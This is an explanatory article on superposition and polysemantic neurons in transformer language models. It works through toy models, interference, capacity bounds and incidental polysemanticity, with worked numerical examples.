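# Superposition in neural networks and memory management in feed-forward layers

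## Features, neurons and the residual stream

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. When features outnumber dimensions, they have to share dimensions, so a reading of one feature contains some error from the others. The hypothesis has practical importance for mechanistic interpretability, the field that uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what it computes. If each neuron stood for one recognisable feature, researchers could study a network neuron by neuron, but this rarely works in large language models.

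A related proposal is that, if space inside a network is scarce, some neurons may clear, maintain or organise what earlier neurons stored rather than compute anything new. Both ideas are about the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and depend on a few details of how it works.

### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible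 next token.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its several heads calculates a weight for the current position and each earlier one, applies a linear map to the residual stream at those positions, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. This lets a pronoun's position receive information about the noun it refers to.

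The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), handles each position separately. With r for the residual stream at one position, it computes

r ← r + W_out · act(W_in · r + b)

W_in is a matrix with one row per neuron, and b holds a constant, called the bias, for each neuron. The function act applies to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. W_out has one column per neuron and brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The formula in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) also rescales r before multiplying it by W_in and adds a second bias at the end, but neither step affects the argument here. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in such models.

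The same formula, for a single neuron, is

a = act(w_in · r + b), after which the neuron adds a · w_out to r

Here w_in is the neuron's row of W_in, w_out is its column of W_out, and b is its bias. The dot product w_in · r measures how far the residual stream extends along w_in. Suppose r = (2, 1), w_in = (1, 0), b = −1 and w_out = (0, 3). The dot product is 2, the bias lowers it to 1, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the neuron adds (0, 3), so r becomes (2, 4). Researchers therefore say that a neuron reads along its input vector and writes along its output vector. Both vectors have as many entries as r, so anyone with the weights can check whether a neuron writes in the direction it reads, the opposite direction, or an unrelated one.

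Layers only ever add to the residual stream. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative.

### Features as directions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first is any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as readily as "cat", whereas networks seem to form the same few natural properties repeatedly. The second is any property that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had learned but chemists had not discovered. The third is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, while granting that it is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues, who had to label their features in advance, chose properties that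 most people would recognise.

What most of this work shares is the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors at some point in the network. A representation is linear if the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". The feature values x can still be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, because only the step from those values to the activation vector is linear.

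There is good reason to expect this form, because a neuron starts with a dot product and so can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way, at least approximately. Support for it comes from linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, and from steering, where adding a direction to the activations changes what a model does. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* counts both as strong evidence, but it also cites a conflicting result in which rescaling the activations in one layer of an image classifier could change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen", even though rescaling leaves their direction unchanged. Linearity is probably a good approximation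 with exceptions.

Features also tend to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head. Sparse features can share space because two features that are rarely present together rarely interfere with each other.

### Why neurons have preferred axes

If features are directions, the architecture gives no reason to expect them to line up with the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Suppose we rotate the stream everywhere by any rotation R. We replace each matrix that writes to the stream, W_out, with R · W_out, and each matrix that reads from it, W_in, with W_in · Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. If r is the original residual stream vector, the neurons now receive W_in · Rᵀ · R · r, which equals W_in · r, as before. The model's predictions are identical, even though every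 coordinate of the stream now holds something different. The architecture therefore gives no more reason to expect a meaning in the seventeenth coordinate than in any other direction.

A similar rotation changes the result inside a feed-forward layer, because the activation function works on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Two features that share a neuron therefore pass through one threshold together instead of each having its own. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

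Contrary to this account, individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalisation (the rescaling step before each layer) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The special coordinates therefore look like a by-product of training, and they give no reason to expect one feature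 per coordinate.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a much-cited example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether some subtle shared property might explain this, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyse, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five features stands for 25 possible relations between features.

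Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one feature, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. Still, many neurons in language models seem hard to label simply. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Some of the remaining neurons may have followed a pattern that GPT-4 missed, or no pattern at all, so the figure is not a direct count of polysemantic neurons.

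Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up part of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference. When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must also respond to more than one feature.

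The reverse does not hold, as an example with two features and two neurons shows. Let x₁ be the strength of "French text" and x₂ the strength of "Python code". In an aligned layer, neuron A carries x₁ and neuron B carries x₂. Rotating this representation by 45 degrees makes neuron A carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and neuron B carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

| Input | Aligned: A, B | Rotated: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
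| Python only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron B's activation, for example, rises for both French and Python. But the two feature directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still at right angles, so a dot product with each recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. The features don't interfere, and there are still only two of them. (A ReLU neuron cannot output −0.71, but a constant bias can keep both values positive, and a later layer can subtract it.) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same rotation to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. In the definition they adopt, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoding procedure can still recover all of them to within a stated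 error. This definition also covers a few features that overlap in a space with enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal. The superposition hypothesis is interesting because it makes the stronger claim that there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

Rotation can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition, and the essay on polysemanticity describes other causes. Training may stop at a solution that works well enough and happens to mix features. Two features that usually occur together may end up on one neuron. Mixing can also be part of a calculation. For example, a small network can multiply x by y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and taking the difference, and its neurons will respond to both x and y although the problem has only two dimensions. The essay's author still expects superposition to account for much of the polysemanticity in real models, and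 has no confirmed case of another cause in a real model. The superposition hypothesis predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding one proves little. A better test is whether some rotation of the layer would give every feature its own axis, which is impossible if the features outnumber the neurons.

An older term, distributed representation, covers both the rotated code and superposition. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts it with local representation, in which single neurons correspond directly to interpretable variables. In a distributed representation, several neurons represent each feature, and each neuron helps represent several features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) argues that the term conflates composition and superposition. Roughly, composition describes an object by combining features, such as a colour and a shape, and it needs no more features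 than dimensions.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1960s, neuroscientists were already discussing how many different things a single nerve cell responds to. In language processing, word embeddings provided an early and unusually clear example of several meanings sharing one representation. They assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear around it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector for a word with several meanings is close to a weighted sum of the vectors those meanings would have if each were a separate word. For "tie", these meanings include the garment and the drawn match. The paper's theory also predicts that each meaning's weight is proportional to how often it occurs.

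They tested this by picking random pairs of ordinary words and replacing both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text. They then learned vectors for the invented words and compared these with the predicted sums. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between prediction and result was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. It stayed above 0.7 even when the invented words had replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, which is far above chance in 300 dimensions.

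Arora and colleagues looked for the senses of real words using sparse coding, a method that finds a set of directions such that every word vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. They used about 2,000 directions, with at most five per word. The words nearest to the five directions for "tie" included "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; "wires" and "cables"; and, by mistake, "soprano" and "baritone". Two thousand directions in a space of 300 dimensions cannot all be at right angles, so this is a code in superposition. It is readable because each word uses so few directions. The approach is limited in that the researchers chose the number of directions themselves and discarded around 100 as meaningless.

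Olah and colleagues applied the term "superposition" to neurons in 2020. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture cannot be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues explained the mixing as a way to save neurons, since a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place. The explanation was plausible, but it was based on one circuit in a network whose full list of features nobody knew. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had defined themselves. These networks represented more features than they had dimensions once the features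 were sparse enough. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

### Two kinds of storage

"Storage" has two meanings in this research. Activations store features while a model processes a prompt. For example, the residual stream at one position may carry the information that the current token ends the name of a landmark and that the surrounding text is French. The model computes these values afresh for every prompt. Weights store knowledge, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and do not change after training. A neuron's input vector might match the direction for the Eiffel Tower while its output vector points towards Paris. The association is then always in the weights, but the Paris feature appears in the residual stream only when the tower comes up. For this reason, one line of research treats feed-forward layers as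 key-value memories. The two kinds of storage can be close, as in word embeddings, where the vector for "tie" is a set of learned weights that the model copies into its activations whenever the word occurs.

Superposition could occur in both the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons. The width of the residual stream limits how many features one position can carry at a time, and the number of weights limits how much information the model can store.

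The memory management proposal concerns activations. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream is likely to be crowded. One feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1, and they communicate through those dimensions with just as many neurons in later layers. The researchers reported hints that some neurons and attention heads reduce this crowding by clearing information from the stream, which they called "memory management". Some neurons, for instance, have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors, so they subtract what they read. The researchers cautioned that such a neuron might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make it part of an ordinary computation.

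Context neurons, which stay active throughout text of one kind, such as French or Python code, raise a similar possibility. By signalling the kind of text, they could allow other neurons to serve one purpose in French and another in English. It is still unclear whether some neurons actually manage stored features in either of these ways, or only appear to because nobody has worked out what they compute.

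## How a layer represents more features than it has dimensions

The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 only store and recover features. These networks isolate representational superposition, in which a layer carries features that an earlier part of the network computed. Computing new features with shared neurons is a separate problem with different limits.

### The toy model

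The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h with only m dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies ReLU. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ, it contributes xᵢ(wⱼ · wᵢ) to that dot product. When i ≠ j, this contribution is interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

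Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would improve a real network's predictions. A floppy-ear detector, for instance, would be important in a network that classifies dog breeds. For a feature with no direction, the bias can supply the feature's average value as a guess. A negative bias can also push small errors below zero, so that ReLU sets them to zero.

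In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five features, and their directions formed a pentagon.

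A network without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, it represented the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it represented more than five, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions. Superposition in this model needs both sparse features and a nonlinear readout. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated these basic results.

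### Two features in one dimension

A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 with probability p = 0.05 and 0 otherwise, independently. The layer stores both in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is the toy model with W = [1, −1] and no bias.

| Features present | Share of inputs | h | Reading of x₁ | Reading of x₂ |
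|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because the features cancel and the input looks the same as one with neither. R², a standard measure of accuracy, is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Here the average squared error is p² = 0.0025 and the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so R² is about 0.95 for each feature.

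Without the ReLU, the best estimate of x₁ is 0.05 + h/2. This gives 0.55 when only x₁ is present, which is too low, and −0.45 when only x₂ is present, when it should be zero. R² is exactly 0.5, and making the features rarer doesn't help, because the mean squared error and the variance shrink in proportion. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature, since the feature may be encoded in a form that takes one more nonlinear step to read.

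The alternative to sharing is to store x₁ perfectly and always read x₂ as 0. The total squared error is then p (0.05), compared with 2p² (0.005) for the shared dimension, so sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below one half. Always guessing the average of x₂ instead of 0 would reduce the 0.05 only to 0.0475.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

The example contains two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, and the network has to avoid reading the absent one as partly present. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and each distorts the reading of the other.

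Sparsity reduces simultaneous interference much more than alternating interference. If p, the probability that each feature is active, falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the share of inputs with exactly one of the two features falls roughly tenfold, from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent. The share with both falls a hundredfold, from 0.25 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. The benefit of representing a feature also falls about tenfold, because the feature is needed less often. Relative to that benefit, simultaneous interference becomes negligible, while alternating interference stays just as harmful and can only be filtered out by a nonlinearity.

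The loss shows the same thing. For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues write it approximately as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, storing only one gives a loss of 1 and W = [1, −1] gives a loss of 2. Shrinking the two weights can bring the second figure down to 1 but no lower, so sharing never wins.

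With the ReLU, and with one feature present at full strength, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now add nothing to the loss, because ReLU sets them to zero. Storing one feature still gives a loss of 1, but storing both with W = [1, −1] gives 0. Inputs with several active features add further terms to the loss, which matter less as features become sparser.

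Features that never occur together interfere even less when they share a dimension. A token is rarely part of both a French and a Japanese passage, so a network could represent those two features as opposite directions even if both were common. If each were present on half of all inputs and they never coincided, the readings would still be perfect. In the toy model, features that exclude each other tend to overlap, usually in opposite directions.

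Features that usually occur together tend to get orthogonal directions if the layer has enough dimensions. If it doesn't, training places them side by side, where a positive overlap does little harm because the other feature is usually present. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used six features in three pairs, and the two features in each pair always occurred together. When the features were sparse, they formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. When they were denser, each pair merged into one direction that represented roughly the sum of its members, and the network no longer represented the difference between them.

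A larger toy model had two groups of features, and the features within each group appeared together. Their directions were almost orthogonal within each group, even though the whole set was in superposition. If language models do the same, a researcher who studies only one kind of text could find very little overlap between the directions of the active features and could underestimate how many features the layer represents.

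Interference also makes the toy networks easier to fool, because small changes to many unimportant inputs can add up along the direction of an important one. When Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input length, vulnerability to these adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial attacks on real networks, which have other good explanations.

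### Abrupt transitions

Importance and sparsity together determine which arrangement has the lowest loss. In the binary example, let x₁ have importance 1 and x₂ a smaller importance I. Leaving out x₂ costs Ip, whereas storing both in opposite directions costs (1 + I)p². The shared arrangement is better when

p < I / (1 + I)

If x₂ is a tenth as important as x₁, it is worth including only when p is below about 9 per cent. As p falls below that value, the better of the two options changes from W = [1, 0] to W = [1, −1], with no stage in between where x₂ is slightly represented.

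Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks, using the toy model's continuous feature values. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. Depending on these two values, the networks left out the second feature, gave it the network's only dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp and resembled those they calculated by comparing the losses of the three arrangements. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

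The analogy is only partly right. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another. He also found a fourth arrangement, with both weights near 0.71, when the features are dense and both important. The network then stores roughly the sum of the two features and cannot distinguish them. Redwood Research found that the regions differ considerably with other activation functions. This model does have sharp transitions, but where they occur, and whether a given boundary is sharp at all, depends on details that don't simply carry over to a language model.

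### Pairs, polygons and fractions of a dimension

More dimensions allow more arrangements of features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, then divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features represented. This ratio stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity because the features had formed opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension. The researchers had expected the ratio to fall steadily as features became sparser.

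They then measured how much of a dimension each feature has. If all directions have length 1, this is

Dᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with no overlaps scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature also overlaps fully with its partner, so it scores 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In trained networks the scores clustered around a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape.

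| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension each | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | both signs |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many such shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so each feature interferes only with others in the same shape, which limits how many errors can add up.

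If no two feature directions have a positive overlap, a single active feature causes no error after ReLU. A space of m dimensions holds at most 2m such directions, and opposite pairs reach this limit, which may explain why they are so common. With more features than that, as in the pentagon, some overlaps must be positive, and the network needs a negative bias to remove the errors they cause. The bias also lowers the readings of features that are present. Longer direction vectors compensate for this when a feature is at full strength, but weak features still read too low.

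Unequal features distort these shapes. When five features formed a pentagon and one of them became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented. Similarly, features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss dropped each time.

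In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity capacity. Training divides capacity among the features, each of which gets between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In a toy model with a quadratic function in place of the ReLU, they found that many features received either a full dimension or nothing. According to Shi and colleagues, features shared dimensions only if their kurtosis was above 3 and their importance was intermediate. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is exactly 3 for a normal distribution. A binary feature that is present 5 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of about 18, which falls below 3 once the feature is present more than about 21 per cent of the time.

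The quadratic model also tended to put the features that shared dimensions into one large block, rather than the small shapes that the ReLU model formed. Sparse features share dimensions in both models, but the polygons look specific to the ReLU model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a peculiarity of their setup.

### When the dimensions are neurons

Like the residual stream, h has had no preferred axes so far. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx).

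The features then lined up with the neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, when the features were dense, the more important ones each had their own neuron and the network left out the rest. As features became sparser, neurons began to respond to two or more of them. At some sparsity levels, the network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

This version has a serious weakness, because recovering the input does not require a ReLU in the middle. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive so that the neurons stay above zero and behave linearly, and a network without biases can imitate their effect if it has enough features. The experiment still shows that a shortage of neurons can make them polysemantic.

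### How many features fit

If every pair of directions may overlap by up to some small amount ε, the number of directions that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, and a much larger overlap is very unlikely. A layer can therefore fit a huge number of directions before any two overlap too much.

The largest overlap also has a lower limit, known as the Welch bound. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is also about 0.03.

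Small overlaps between pairs of features are not enough, however, because several features may be present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, as far apart as possible. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the other two at 0, lands on the same point as a salmon colour with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3, so no method of reading the point could tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours may be present, every point has only one interpretation, but this rules out salmon and white, which need all three.

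The number of features present at once is usually written k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues work out how large k can be for the toy model's own readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when the features are binary. They require the readout only to identify which features are present, not to recover their exact values.

In one example, a layer of 25 neurons represents 50 features, with directions chosen so that any two overlap by either 1/7 or −1/7. When three features are present, an absent feature receives at most 1/7 from each, so it reads at most 3/7. A present feature would read 1 on its own, and each of the other two can lower that by at most 1/7, so it reads at least 5/7. A threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 therefore always separates present features from absent ones. With four features present, an absent feature can rise to 4/7 and a present one can fall to 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination.

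When directions are this evenly spread and features far outnumber neurons, the limit is about half the square root of the number of neurons. This is the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Usually positive and negative errors partly cancel, and in the same example Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a combination of six features that the readout identifies correctly. They also prove that if features are present at random, the readout works on almost every input as long as the average number present is well below m/log n.

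That grows much faster than √m, but the constants in the proof are large. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, with overlaps as small as the Welch bound allows, the guarantee covers an average of about 49 present features at a 1 per cent failure rate, compared with a worst-case limit of 50. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it may well be pessimistic, but it doesn't yet show that a layer of realistic width can handle many more features on typical inputs than in the worst case.

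The limit depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) for a single linear map that must recover every combination of up to k of n features, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error ε on each feature. A width of order k² log n / ε² is enough. A width of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary if ε is below one half, n is large enough, and k is at least 2 and grows no faster than log n. This lower bound holds even if the best directions for writing and reading differ. The width therefore has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

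Sparse optimisation, a method from compressed sensing, needs a much smaller width. Given h, it finds the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce exactly h. For suitable directions, including random ones, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every combination of k features exactly.

| Way of reading | What it recovers | Width needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
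| One linear map | All values, approximately, for every combination | Between (k²/log k) · log(n/k) and k² log n |
| ReLU(WᵀWx + b), evenly spread directions | Which features are present, for every combination | k² |
| ReLU(WᵀWx + b), evenly spread directions | Which features are present, for almost all random combinations | k log n |
| Sparse optimisation | All values, exactly, for every combination | k log(n/k) |

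These results are compatible because they concern different ways of recovering features from h. The next layer applies only a dot product and a simple nonlinearity to h, while a researcher analysing the network can run an optimisation. A layer may therefore hold features that a researcher could recover but that the next layer cannot use accurately in one step.

A layer can represent exponentially many features in its number of dimensions only if the number present at once stays fixed as the total grows. In the toy model, each feature is present with a fixed probability q = 1 − S, so doubling the number of features also doubles the number present. Elhage and colleagues point out that the width must then be at least of order nq log(1/q) for n features, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring the constant, this allows about 22 features per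 dimension if each is present on 1 per cent of inputs, and about 145 if each is present on 0.1 per cent. The amount of superposition possible in a language model therefore depends heavily on how rare its features are, and nobody has measured this for a complete set of features.

### Sharing without a shortage

Everything so far assumes that features share neurons because there are too few neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) argues that features can also share neurons by accident, even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and presents it as a cause that can operate alongside superposition.

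Their toy model resembles the earlier one but adds a penalty on the absolute size of each hidden activation. At the start of training, every feature has small random weights to all m neurons. The pressure to represent a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

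In a layer with m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs should share a strongest neuron. In half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training moves one of them to another neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so each feature contributes a negative amount to the other's reading. ReLU removes this contribution, leaving no error for training to reduce by separating the features. The result is the arrangement W = [1, −1] from the earlier example, even though there is room for each feature to have its own neuron.

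This predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096, which has 16 neurons per feature. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula fairly well. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* also reports the effect with noise in the neurons, so the penalty is not the only possible cause.

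The experiment shows that accidental sharing can happen, but not how common it is when features coincide, because the training inputs contained only one feature at a time. Opposite features on one neuron cancel when both are present. If that happened in training, the error would push them apart, with a strength that depends on how often they coincide. For two unrelated rare features, the push could be too weak to matter, but the experiment doesn't test this.

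A researcher who mistakes why features share neurons could make the sharing worse while trying to reduce it. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, penalising hidden activations removed superposition, though it also raised the loss. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, a similar penalty drives unrelated features onto the same neuron.

The most direct way to test whether a layer represents more features than it has dimensions is to count the features that a single decoder can recover from it. Counting is easy in toy models, where researchers choose the features, but nobody has a complete list of features for a language model.

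Widening the layer is another way to test why features share neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage should stop once every feature can have its own neuron, whereas accidental sharing should decline in proportion to 1/m and continue well beyond that point. This test is also hard to apply because the number of features is unknown and may exceed any width that researchers can afford to train.

One could also train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Accidental pairings should change from run to run, whereas some pairings should recur under superposition, which should favour features that rarely occur together. But a rare feature may have thousands of equally good partners, in which case its pairings would vary under superposition too.

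A more informative experiment would start training with the features already on separate neurons. If they stay separate and the network performs just as well, the original sharing was an accident of the starting weights. If they merge again, or if keeping them apart raises the loss, the layer probably needs the space that sharing saves. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer ran a similar experiment in toy models with enough neurons for every feature. They obtained monosemantic networks by changing the initialisation and training, and concluded that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity may not hurt performance. Lecomte and colleagues call for measuring the same trade-off in networks trained on real tasks.

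## How feed-forward neurons compute more features than there are neurons

Feed-forward layers also compute new features, for example by combining "the previous word is *high*" and "the current word is *school*" into "this is the phrase *high school*". In computational superposition, a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, and each neuron helps compute many of them. Gurnee and colleagues consider this more complex and less well understood than storing features.

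One difficulty is that interference passes through the nonlinearity. Take a neuron that computes whether two features are both present, where each feature is 0 or 1:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ is absent but interference gives it a value of 0.3. If x₂ is also absent, the sum is −0.7 and ReLU removes the error. If x₂ is present, the neuron outputs 0.3 when it should output 0, and later layers compute with the wrong value. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer doubled them, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, and an absent feature's value would be closer to 1 (present) than to 0 (absent).

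In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compute the absolute value of each input feature. This normally takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between them. Shi and colleagues describe one way the network controlled the resulting errors. When a feature raised the output for an unrelated feature, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

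### Counting sets of neurons

Suppose 100 neurons have to recognise word pairs such as "high school", and only one pair can end at any given word. We assign each pair a different set of three neurons. When a pair occurs, its three neurons output 1 and the other 97 output 0. There are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 possible sets. To check for a pair, a later layer adds the outputs of its three neurons. The sum is 3 for the pair that occurred and at most 2 for any other, because two different sets share at most two neurons. A threshold of 2.5 identifies the pair, so 100 neurons can represent 161,700 features.

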